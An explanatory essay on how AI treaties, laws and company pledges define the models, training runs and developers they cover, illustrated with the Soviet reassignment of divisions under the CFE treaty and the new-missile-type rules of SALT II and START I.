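# How treaties and pledges define the AI systems, training runs and organisations they cover

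## What a commitment has to define, and how coverage is lost

A treaty, law or company pledge about artificial intelligence applies only to the things, activities and organisations specified in its coverage clause. Negotiators in arms control and export control have worked on such clauses for decades, because they had to define which missiles belong to one type and which chips need a licence. Legislatures and companies now face the same problem as they write rules for training large models or promise to hold back from it. A party can break a commitment openly, or it can do something the coverage clause doesn't include. It may do this to escape the limit or for ordinary commercial reasons, or because the drafters meant to leave that thing out.

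Suppose a company, Firm A, publishes a one-sentence pledge: "Firm A will not train Model 7." Training a model means using large amounts of data to compute its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Firm A could still get what it gave up in at least four ways without breaking the pledge as written.

Firm A can build the model it had planned and sell it as Nova, a renaming that changes only the label. It can also keep computing and call the work something other than training. Model 6 already exists and the pledge does not mention it, so several months of "refinement" might bring it to where Model 7 was meant to be. A sister company, Firm B, can borrow the engineers and chips and train Model 7 itself. This is reassignment, which means moving a covered thing or activity to an owner or category outside the text. States have done it with soldiers, as when the Soviet Union transferred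 army divisions to its navy around the time of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. If the pledge defined "Model 7" as a model with at least 400 billion parameters, Firm A could redesign the model to have 399 billion and lose almost no ability.

Firm A may have made these changes for ordinary business reasons. Companies rename products for marketing, move work between subsidiaries for tax purposes, and shrink models because small ones are cheaper to run. An outsider who sees only the result can rarely tell whether a company meant to evade the commitment, which is a good reason to fix the commitment's wording instead of arguing about motives.

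### Actors, activities and objects

The grammar of the pledge shows where the repairs have to go. A coverage clause fixes an actor (who has the duty), an activity (what the actor must not do, or must report) and an object (what the activity is done to). For each of them a drafter has four tools. Listing by name covers something by naming it. Definition by characteristics covers anything that has stated measurable properties, whatever its label. A purpose criterion covers a thing according to what it is for. A threshold is a number above which a thing or actor falls within the rule, and it needs a counting rule, which settles what goes into the sum and to whom the sum belongs. Applied to the invented pledge, the tools give wordings like these:

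| | Actor | Activity | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing by name | Firm A | "training" | Model 7 |
| Definition by characteristics | Firm A and every company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares its owner | any computation that changes a model's parameters | any model with the architecture set out in an annex |
| Purpose criterion | any organisation set up to build advanced AI | any work meant to make a model more capable | any model intended to succeed Model 6 |
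| Threshold | any company with revenue above a stated sum | any training run above a stated number of operations | any model with at least 400 billion parameters |

A commitment that defines what it covers by name is easy to check, but also easy to avoid. Anyone can look up whether Firm A sells a product called Model 7, and Firm A can avoid coverage by choosing another name. A definition based on purpose is hard to avoid, since a successor to Model 6 is still a successor whatever it is called and whichever subsidiary builds it. It is also hard to check, because the evidence is in planning documents and people's intentions. Characteristics and thresholds fall somewhere between. They still apply if a system is renamed, and an inspector with enough access can measure them, but engineers also know exactly how far they can go without being covered.

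Guidance on legal drafting tends to favour defining things by their characteristics over listing them. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a review of the definitions in use, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) cite an international standard on terminology under which a bare list of instances is an inadequate definition. They also ask that each element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documentable, a test that criteria based on purpose often fail. Their case against lists is weaker in practice, because a list can work well where the covered things are few and slow to be replaced, provided that someone has the authority to add to it.

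A name also leaves open how much a system can change and still count as the one named. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, separates the question of whether a system remains the same after an update from the question of whether two copies or variants existing at the same time count as one system. The Model 7 pledge settles neither question, so it is unclear whether the pledge covers a half-size version that Firm A trains alongside the main one.

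### Good faith and ordinary meaning

Treaty law partly answers such questions for states. Its central text is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, Trans-Lex copy). Article 26 obliges the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith, so a party may not look for a reading that makes its promise meaningless. Under Article 31, interpreters give the terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. If Firm A were a state and its pledge a treaty, the claim that Nova is not Model 7 would have to be tested against what the parties had wanted to prevent.

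The convention's own coverage clause is well drafted. *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht* (1969), the Dutch government's copy on Overheid.nl, defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". States therefore cannot take a treaty outside the convention by calling it a memorandum.

Good faith offers only limited protection, though. A numerical threshold has its ordinary meaning, so 399 billion falls below a threshold of 400 billion. Article 26 also doesn't expressly forbid acts that undermine a treaty without violating its wording. Ukraine told the International Court of Justice in March 2022 that some of the article's drafters had seen an advantage in adding a duty to abstain from acts calculated to frustrate a treaty's object and purpose, according to Live Law's *Ukraine v Russia Live Updates from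 International Court of Justice Hearing* (2022), but the article does not contain those words. The rule applies only to treaties in force, as Salmon points out in *1969 Vienna Convention*, a commentary on Article 26, so a party that rearranges its forces beforehand does not breach it. *Comments on Art. 15 of the ILC's 1966 Draft Articles* (Morvay, 1967) examined a proposal that would have closed part of this gap by obliging states not to frustrate the object of a proposed treaty during negotiations. Under Article 18 of the final convention, the duty starts later, once a state has signed or otherwise committed itself.

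The convention applies to treaties between states, and there is no comparable body of rules for interpreting a company's pledge. Treaty disputes do not always reach a court, because states have to accept its jurisdiction, but a treaty has at least one other party with standing to object. Firm A wrote its pledge without another party and normally decides for itself what the pledge means.

Domestic law may apply indirectly to a pledge. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in an American law journal, suggests that voluntary safety commitments could give rise to a duty of care, the obligation in negligence law to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and that a company that falsely claims to follow its own safety policy could face a claim for false advertising. The article offers these as possibilities and cites no judgment against an AI developer. A judge in such a case would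 ask whether carelessness had injured someone or a claim had misled them, which is a different question from whether Nova is Model 7.

### The vocabulary of AI training

The word "train" in the pledge covers several stages of work. The organisation that trains a model is its developer (the EU AI Act uses "provider"). A training run is one continuous or connected process of computing a model's parameters from data. It usually begins with pre-training, a long stage on a large and varied dataset that gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training is all later training, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rates the model's outputs and the developer adjusts the parameters towards higher scores. The customer uses a system, which is a model together with its interface, standing instructions, filters and tools.

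If "train" means pre-training alone, Firm A can still make its models considerably more capable by other methods. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many methods applied after pre-training, such as better prompting, improve a model's abilities as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and that some match an increase of more than twentyfold. It also describes these methods as far cheaper than pre-training, but that reflects how developers divided their budgets when the article appeared, and they can divide them differently.

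Distillation makes it harder to define which model a commitment covers, as well as which activity. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classes the student as a new and independent model, which regulators may have to assess separately. A compressed copy of the teacher, by contrast, may count as a modified derivative of it. So if Firm A had promised only to stop further training of an existing Model 7, a student distilled from it would fall outside the promise, even though the student might do much of what Model 7 does.

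Thresholds for training runs usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Developers can estimate the total before they start, with a widely used rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of words into which developers cut the training text. The 6 is a count of operations. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training procedure works out the correction. (In models that send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters actually in use.)

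Pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³, or 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so this run is 4 percent below the threshold. If the developer then post-trains the model on another trillion tokens, that adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP, for a total of 1.02 × 10²⁵. The model is then above the threshold only if the counting rule adds the two stages together.

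There is no agreed standard for which computation counts towards a threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning, while the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The article argues that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because a developer who uses less computation generally gets a weaker model. This is persuasive if the developer would have to halve a run to stay below the threshold, but much less so if trimming it by a few percent would be enough. The article acknowledges that companies might find "creative ways" to account for the computation they use, and it mentions proposals to monitor runs below the threshold for signs that a developer has split up or outsourced its training.

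### How unsettled the basic terms are

A drafter who wanted to replace "Model 7" with a definition would find no standard one to copy. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic records, kept 37 studies, and searched the documents of governments, standards bodies and other organisations by hand. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" or related terms and 43 of "AI model" or related terms, with some counted twice. Most of the official definitions derive from texts of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries, and the OECD's usage has changed. In 2019 it described a model as a representation of the environment in which a system operates. A 2024 memorandum used "model" in five ways, including to mean a component of a system and any function that turns inputs into outputs.

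Sun and colleagues propose narrow definitions. A model consists of trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that joins them. A small set of extra trained parameters attached to a finished model is therefore part of the model, but a system's standing instructions and any database it searches for answers are not. This distinction is clear enough to administer, and it would let Firm A use better instructions, tools and documents to improve a product built on Model 6 without training anything. They do not claim to settle how much retraining turns one model into another.

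Companies already draw the line between a model and a system in different places. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product around the model. The distinction mattered more in the dispute over Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. Regulators objected to a system built on up to three billion images, and the company replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of facial data. Clearview went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law, so Clearview's continued operation in the United States doesn't show that its argument succeeded.

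Legislation is no more uniform. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI in places that host no developer of the most advanced models, from Kenya and Brazil to Japan and the EU. The EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI by a model's "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks. Of the 101 instruments surveyed, 42 define this class or something equivalent, while the other 59 (58 percent) address it without defining it. Only 20 of the 101 are binding law, and 15 of those (75 percent) contain no definition.

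Existing definitions mostly identify what they cover by its characteristics. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition, and fifteen of those rely on a written description, on the kind of content a model produces, or on both. Only the EU and South Korea add a threshold and a power to designate particular models, which amounts to listing them by name. Half of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected describe a model, and four describe a system in the EU's sense. Many of the others leave it unclear whether a rule applies to training a model, to deploying a system built on it, or to both.

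A commitment can sometimes cover AI systems without defining them. The survey includes instruments written in technology-neutral language if they target a harm such as voice cloning and expressly extend to AI-generated material. A ban like this applies whichever model made the recording. A missing definition matters far more for duties on developers, who have to know whether a planned training run is covered before they commit chips to it.

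## The Soviet divisions moved to the navy under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the heavy weapons an army would need for a large surprise attack on the continent. The sixteen members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty defined the weapons in measurable terms and set a broad rule for counting them, but from the day of signature the Soviet Union and the other 21 signatories disagreed about whether several thousand Soviet tanks, guns and armoured vehicles counted. The Soviet high command had moved army divisions to the navy, and the Soviet government held that the treaty did not apply to naval forces.

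### What the treaty counted

The treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. A single state could hold about a third of the two alliances' combined total, which for tanks meant 13,300. The limits applied to the parties' land territory from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, including their European islands. The parties had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to meet them.

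The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (official British text, Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) combines several of the drafting tools described above. It defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre with a 360-degree traverse. Artillery must have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres. A protocol also lists the existing types by name, and the parties could update that list without amending the treaty.

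The main counting rule, in Article III, applied the limits to "all" equipment in the five categories within the area, with seven exceptions. Equipment did not count if it was still being manufactured, was used only for research and development, belonged to a historical collection, had been decommissioned and awaited disposal, awaited export, or was crossing the area within seven days. Only the remaining exception depended on who held the equipment. It allowed organisations whose peacetime job was internal security, such as paramilitary forces, to hold armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters outside the limits, but their tanks, artillery and combat aircraft still counted.

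A state could use an exception only in line with its "normal practices". *Article III*, the US government's commentary on the rule, gives the example of a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then declared 500. If asked, a state that reported an unusually high number of exempt items in more than two successive annual data exchanges had to explain them in the Joint Consultative Group, where every party had a seat.

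### From the data exchange to the halt in ratification

When the parties signed the treaty, they exchanged figures on their forces. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US government account of the eventual settlement, the Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 items that should have counted. Six organisations held them: the Naval Infantry (the Soviet marines), Coastal Defence, the Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defence, the internal security forces, and DOSAAF, a society that gave civilians military training. Much of the naval equipment came from three motorised rifle divisions that the high command had moved from the army to Naval Infantry and Coastal Defence.

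The Soviet Union had also moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals before it signed the treaty. The other states disliked this too, but *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* notes that it was legal because there was not yet a treaty. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) attributes the movement partly to unilateral Soviet cuts and withdrawal agreements with other governments, and partly to the Soviet defence establishment's wish to avoid destroying the equipment. Unlike the reassigned divisions, the equipment beyond the Urals was clearly outside the area the treaty covered.

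The parties had 90 days to correct their data. In February 1991 the Soviet government agreed to count DOSAAF's equipment and the tanks and artillery of the internal security forces, but still left out almost 5,500 items. US Secretary of State James Baker said he would recommend against sending the treaty to the Senate, and the White House backed him. The other signatories also rejected the Soviet interpretation and put off ratification, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger*.

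American officials disagreed about why the Soviet Union had moved the divisions to its navy. Pentagon officials told the newspaper that it was mostly "plain old chiseling". A State Department expert thought that the Soviet General Staff wanted navies included in the next negotiation, and wanted to keep as many weapons as it could now that the Warsaw Pact no longer provided a buffer. These are American guesses about Soviet motives, and the legal question does not depend on them.

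Soviet negotiators first offered to transfer no more units to the navy if the three divisions could stay there, but the United States and its allies refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty* reported that in March 1991 the Soviet negotiators offered to count half of about 5,000 disputed items. The allies rejected this too, because they wanted Moscow to give up its reinterpretation of the treaty. If they had agreed to count half, they would have accepted in principle that a state could remove equipment from the limits by giving it to another service. By then the dispute was also delaying a treaty on strategic nuclear arms and a summit meeting.

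A visit to Washington in May by General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, broke the deadlock. Baker and the Soviet foreign minister agreed terms on 1 June, and the 22 signatories met in Vienna on 14 June to adopt them.

### Why the published figures differ

Accounts of the dispute put the number of items at about 3,000, about 5,000, over 6,000 or 6,289. The clearest breakdown comes from the corrected Soviet data of February 1991:

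| Organisation | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal Defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval Infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All four | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

The Los Angeles Times put the tanks and other equipment in the three transferred divisions at 3,000 items. The two naval organisations together had 3,738 items, some of which the Naval Infantry may have owned before the transfer. The 5,000 items in the March offer appear to be the rounded total for all four organisations. The figure of "over 6,000" refers to the data as first submitted, when the Soviet government was also leaving out equipment held by DOSAAF and the internal security forces.

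The figure of 6,289 is harder to explain. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* gives it as the number of items transferred to the four organisations in the table, without a breakdown. Those four held only 5,457 items in the corrected data, so 6,289 is probably the exact figure behind "over 6,000" and includes the other two organisations. The US government's analysis also doesn't support the word "transferred", because it gives only what each organisation held.

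### The two readings of Article III

The Soviet Union argued that a division under naval command was a naval force, so the treaty did not cover its tanks. In January 1989 the participating states had agreed a mandate for the talks, which opens *Chairman's Statement*, that kept naval forces off the agenda. The treaty's preamble names this mandate as a guide to the negotiators. Archie Hamilton, a British defence minister, told Parliament that December that all the participants had agreed to exclude maritime forces (Hansard, 1989). The United States had insisted on the exclusion, and the State Department expert who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said that naval forces were outside the treaty "as we demanded".

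The Soviet position has some merit. The Western states had kept their fleets out of the talks, and they objected when the Soviet Union used the same exclusion for troops on land.

The other signatories relied on the wording of Article III, which counts equipment by type and location, whoever owns it. None of the seven exceptions mentions naval units. The exception for internal security forces shows that the drafters could exempt equipment because of who held it. The parties also dealt with some naval equipment expressly, in a separate declaration on land-based naval aircraft issued on the day of signature (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces*, 1990). The US commentary on Article III treats this declaration as a further exception to the counting rule. There would have been little need for the declaration if the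 treaty had already excluded everything under naval command.

The treaty's text supports the other 21 signatories. Article III covers "all" battle tanks within the area, which under the Vienna Convention's test of ordinary meaning includes a marine regiment's tanks. The mandate for the talks is relevant context, and it excluded naval forces. But it described the subject of the talks as forces based on land, so it makes sense to read the exclusion as applying to fleets. The mandate is not enough to add an eighth exception to the treaty's list of seven. The fullest statements of this argument come from the US government, a party to the dispute, but anyone can check them against the treaty, and the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies read Article III the same way.

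### The Joint Consultative Group and the compromise

The treaty sent disputes to the Joint Consultative Group, not to a court or arbitrator. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group's job was to resolve ambiguities, questions of interpretation, technical issues and disputes over verification (the collection and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps a commitment). The group worked by consensus, so the Soviet Union could block any finding against itself. The other states could raise their objections to the data there, but American and Soviet officials worked out the settlement between themselves.

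The settlement let both governments keep their legal positions. The Soviet Union made a binding statement "outside the framework of the Treaty", and the other 21 states accepted it in binding statements of their own. The negotiators invented the phrase "conventional armaments and equipment in the Treaty-limited categories" to refer to the disputed tanks without saying whether the treaty limited them.

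The Soviet Union gave up most of the substance of its claim. It accepted caps on the equipment of Naval Infantry and Coastal Defence at the levels in the table, and it agreed to count this equipment against its national allowance, which was 13,150 for tanks. If the two naval organisations kept all 933 of their tanks, the rest of the Soviet forces in the area could have 12,217. For every tank the navy gave up, the army could keep one more. Moving a tank from the army to the navy therefore no longer reduced the number counted.

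The Soviet Union also had to make extra reductions equal to the naval holdings: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It had to destroy or convert half of the tanks inside the treaty's area. American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 is 466.5. The Soviet negotiators replied that it would be "absurd" to destroy half a tank, and agreed to 467.

Section VI of the Soviet statement is the most useful fix for later cases. Under it, all land-based equipment in the limited categories counts towards the treaty's limits "irrespective of assignment", unless the statement, the treaty or the declaration on naval aircraft provides otherwise. The Soviet Union could therefore not avoid the limits by reassigning equipment to an organisation the treaty did not cover, even one nobody had yet thought of. Some US laws on frontier AI developers similarly cover a company together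 with its affiliates. Section VI also covered the 18 civil defence vehicles, because no exception existed for them.

In return, the other states made several concessions. The 1,701 armoured personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces stayed outside the treaty's limits under the exception for internal security, but had their own cap. The Soviet Union could withdraw 1,492 of the disputed items beyond the Urals if it destroyed or converted an equal number there. It also never had to admit that its reading of Article III was wrong. Senators Joseph Biden, Claiborne Pell and Jesse Helms had wanted the Senate to make that admission a condition of ratification. This would have settled the principle more clearly, but it would have required the Soviet General Staff to accept a public defeat.

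On the same day in June, a Soviet representative made a weaker promise about some of the equipment already east of the Urals. He told the Joint Consultative Group that his government would destroy or convert 14,500 items there by the end of 1995. The *Letter of Transmittal* that accompanied the treaty to the Senate classes this as a political commitment, while the statements on Article III are legally binding. Russia inherited the promise and, six weeks before the deadline, said it could not meet it because of the cost. In May 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000.

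The treaty still exempted some equipment held by internal security forces, so those forces were the obvious place to try reassignment again. Stanislav Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, claimed in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* (1995) that this had happened. He wrote that an American counterpart had advised Moiseyev to move the disputed divisions to the interior ministry, and that the ministry's troops later held thousands of exempt tanks, guns and other weapons. He cites no record of the conversation, and the treaty contradicts part of his claim. It counted tanks and artillery even if internal security forces held them, as well as those forces' infantry fighting vehicles above the first 1,000. It set no such ceiling for armoured personnel carriers, so reassignment could still exempt those, subject to the test of normal practices.

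### What inspectors could and could not establish

The two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. The Soviet government reported how many tanks its naval units had, and the June statement used those numbers. Satellites could photograph the tanks, and inspectors with access could count them and measure their guns, but this would not have shown whether a division was "naval". A tank looks the same whichever service commands it, and a government can transfer it to another service by signing an order. An inspector could have asked to see the order, but it would only have confirmed a transfer that nobody denied.

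In another dispute over the same data, American officials at first suspected that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. Soviet diplomats replied that the missing equipment had been moved east, and by January 1991 US intelligence had reduced its estimate of the gap to 2,000 or 3,000 items. Evidence could narrow this disagreement because it was about where equipment had been on a particular date. A counting rule based on type and place raises questions of this kind, whereas the Soviet reading of the treaty would have made coverage depend on how a state described its own forces.

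Reassignment still made equipment harder to inspect, because a division moved to the navy could refuse inspections that an army division at a declared site had to accept. Each state's quota of mandatory inspections rose with the number of units and sites it declared. The Senate committee's *Inspections and Verification* explains that this count did not include naval and coastal defence forces on land. The June statement opened them only to challenge inspections, which the host could decline. Soviet negotiators conceded that systematic refusal would amount to rejecting their obligation to ensure effective verification, and their government agreed to report on these units in the same detail as on its army.

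### Look-alike vehicles

A state can also relabel the vehicle instead of its owner. Armies use the same armoured chassis to carry infantry, ammunition or radios, and the treaty was meant to count only the infantry carriers. If labels had decided which vehicles counted, a state could have renamed its infantry carriers as ammunition carriers and kept them all.

The treaty exempts "look-alikes" from its limits. A look-alike has the same chassis as a personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle and resembles it from the outside, but has no gun of 20 millimetres or more and has been built or altered so that it cannot carry a combat infantry squad. For the MT-LB, a Soviet personnel carrier, a footnote in the protocol on existing types prescribes removing the seats along one side and welding ammunition racks in their place. The protocol calls the altered vehicle the MT-LB-AT. The June settlement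 let the Soviet Union convert 753 MT-LBs in this way instead of destroying them.

A new name therefore had to come with a physical change that an inspector could see by looking inside. A workshop could presumably reverse this modest change by cutting out the racks and refitting the seats. The treaty partly guarded against this by requiring states to report look-alikes in the exchange of data, even though its limits did not cover them, so the other parties would know how many there were and where to look for them. The June statement also made those in Soviet naval units subject to challenge inspections.

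## When a modified missile counts as a new type: SALT II, START and the INF Treaty

Engineers keep modifying a missile while it is in service, for example by lengthening a stage, fitting a lighter guidance unit or switching to a better fuel. A treaty that restricts "new types" therefore needs a rule for when a modified missile counts as one. The United States and the Soviet Union had to settle this question in SALT II (1979), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) and START I (1991). Under two of these treaties, one government later claimed to have updated a permitted missile, while the other said the resulting missile was illegal.

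### What the 1972 agreement left open

The negotiators of SALT II could learn from a recent failure in the 1972 interim agreement, which the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) had produced. The agreement covered launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), mostly underground silos. It barred both states from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it didn't define a heavy missile. The two governments agreed only that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent.

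A silo is roughly a cylinder, so widening it by 15 percent adds 32 percent to its volume (1.15² = 1.32). Deepening it by 15 percent as well brings the increase to 52 percent (1.15³ = 1.52). The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a sceptical study by a conservative think tank, pointed out that nobody had written down whether the limit applied to one dimension or to both. After agreeing to the limit, the Soviet Union began replacing the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had about 100. American intelligence did not find that the silos had exceeded the limit.

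In 1972 the United States announced that it would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest existing light missile. The Soviet delegation refused to agree, so the statement was not binding. The State Department later accepted that the SS-19's size was not a violation.

SALT II dealt with both problems. It capped the increase in a silo's volume at 32 percent of the original, however a state divided the increase between width and depth. It also defined new missiles by their own characteristics, rather than only by their silos as the 1972 agreement had done.

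### Six characteristics and a 5 percent tolerance

Article IV(9) of SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), barred both states from flight-testing or deploying new types of ICBM, except for one new light type each. An agreed statement defines a new type as a missile that differs from the ICBMs already flight-tested as of 1 May 1979 in the number of stages, in the type of propellant in any stage (liquid or solid), or by more than 5 percent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere, the mechanism that aims and releases those vehicles, and the decoys.

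The date in the definition fixes the baseline. If a missile tested before May 1979 was 20 metres long, every later version had to measure between 19 and 21 metres to count as the same type. If the treaty had compared each version with the one before, five successive increases of 5 percent would have produced a missile of 25.5 metres (20 × 1.05⁵), 28 percent longer than the original, without any version counting as a new type.

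The limits on weight also restrict how much a designer can gain from the permitted increases in size. A missile that is 5 percent longer and 5 percent wider has almost 16 percent more volume (1.05³ ≈ 1.158), and filling the extra space with propellant would push the missile past the launch-weight tolerance.

No 1979 missile could serve as the baseline for the one new type that each state was allowed, so the negotiators wrote a second rule. The first launch fixed the number of stages and the propellants. The twenty-fifth launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, fixed the four measurements. Over the twelve launches ending with that one, none of the four could vary by more than 10 percent. The state also had to notify the other of the relevant launch dates. Its engineers therefore had up to two dozen flights to change the design before the 5 percent tolerance applied.

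The parties relaxed the tolerance only for reductions. An old missile could lose more than 5 percent of its launch-weight or throw-weight if it carried fewer reentry vehicles or decoys. Otherwise, a state would have created a forbidden new type by taking warheads off a missile.

### The SS-25 and the missing data on the SS-13

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tested two ICBMs that the United States considered new, the SS-24 and the SS-25, only one of which could be the permitted new type. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Soviet government maintained that the SS-25 was a legal modification of the SS-13, a missile deployed in the late 1960s that had performed poorly. In June 1985 Tass, the Soviet news agency, rejected President Ronald Reagan's charges and insisted that no second new type existed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

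The Soviet claim held only if the SS-25 had the same number of stages and type of propellant as the SS-13 and was within 5 percent of it on all four measurements. American officials said that the SS-25's throw-weight was more than 5 percent greater, which would have been enough by itself to make it a new type.

Their second argument was that the SS-25's single warhead was too light for the missile's throw-weight. If a single-warhead missile had a device for aiming its reentry vehicle, another agreed statement required that vehicle to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. Without this rule, a state could test a missile with one light warhead and later use the spare capacity to carry more. The rule applied to types tested before May 1979, so the Soviet Union could not avoid it by calling the SS-25 an old missile. On the American figures, the SS-25 was therefore illegal either as a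 new type, because it exceeded the limit on new types, or as an SS-13, because its warhead was too light.

*NSDD 161*, a directive of the Reagan administration, describes the evidence from two years of SS-25 tests as "convincing". But applying a percentage limit also required figures for the older SS-13, and the Los Angeles Times reported that American intelligence agencies admitted their data on that missile were spotty. Suppose that analysts put an old missile's throw-weight at 500 kilograms, give or take 15 percent, so that the true figure lies between 425 and 575. A modified version may carry at most 5 percent more, which puts the limit somewhere between 446 and 604. Even if analysts measured the new missile perfectly, at 550 kilograms, they could not tell whether it was legal. A difference much larger than the uncertainty would still show a violation, and the directive's wording suggests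 that American analysts believed they had found one.

The negotiators fixed a date for the baseline but did not record any missile's measurements on that date, so the treaty gave no figures for the old missile to compare with those of a new one. The parties' agreed database listed how many launchers, bombers and air-launched missiles each state had in each category, but it contained no lengths or weights.

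For information about the new missile, the Americans depended heavily on telemetry, the readings that a missile transmits to its makers during a test. SALT II let a state encrypt telemetry unless the encryption impeded verification, which left the testing state to judge what the other side needed to know. *NSDD 161* accuses the Soviet Union of abusing this freedom. In a later report, Reagan also complained of Soviet efforts to hide which launchers belonged to which missiles, and warned that this could make it harder to assess "the critical parameters of any future missile". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* quoted the warning.

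SALT II never entered into force. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the United States never ratified it. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* explains that each signatory still had a duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. *NSDD 161* treats the Soviet duty as a legal obligation before 1981 and a "political commitment" from 1982. Both governments claimed to observe the treaty, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. It was due to expire at the end of 1985. Reagan said he would keep honouring its terms after that, but he changed his mind in 1986. The Soviet Union could have tested the SS-25 without breaching a treaty in force, but it argued that the missile met the treaty's definition.

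### Which missiles START I treated as new

When the two states signed START I in July 1991, they listed the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types. The US State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives their Soviet names as RS-12 and RS-12M, names that still imply the second missile is a version of the first. The list settled how to count the SS-25 from then on, but not who had been right in the 1980s, because the parties listed existing types by name without having to apply any percentage to them.

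Both treaties give each government's name for a missile. For example, the copy of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) on the US National Academies' website lists RS-18 as the Soviet name and SS-19 as the American name for the same Soviet missile. Giving both names prevents disputes about which missile is meant and keeps a state from gaining anything by renaming one.

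For future missiles START I had a definitions annex, published as the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*. It kept the six kinds of characteristic from SALT II but changed most of the numbers:

| Characteristic | New type under SALT II | New type under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | any change in number | any change in number |
| Propellant | any change of type | any change of type |
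| Launch-weight | more than 5% different | at least 10% different |
| Length | more than 5% different | at least 10% different, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | more than 5% different at the widest point | at least 5% different in the first stage |
| Throw-weight | more than 5% different | at least 21% greater, if the first stage's length also changes by at least 5% |

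START I required a larger change than SALT II because new types had different consequences under it. SALT II banned all but one new type, so a state had an incentive to present a changed missile as an existing type. START I generally allowed new types and gave each one a new warhead count, so a state could benefit from claiming that an old missile was new. The wide thresholds kept states from getting a more convenient count through a trivial change. Heavy ICBMs were an exception, because START I banned new types of heavy ICBM and any increase in the launch-weight or throw-weight of existing ones.

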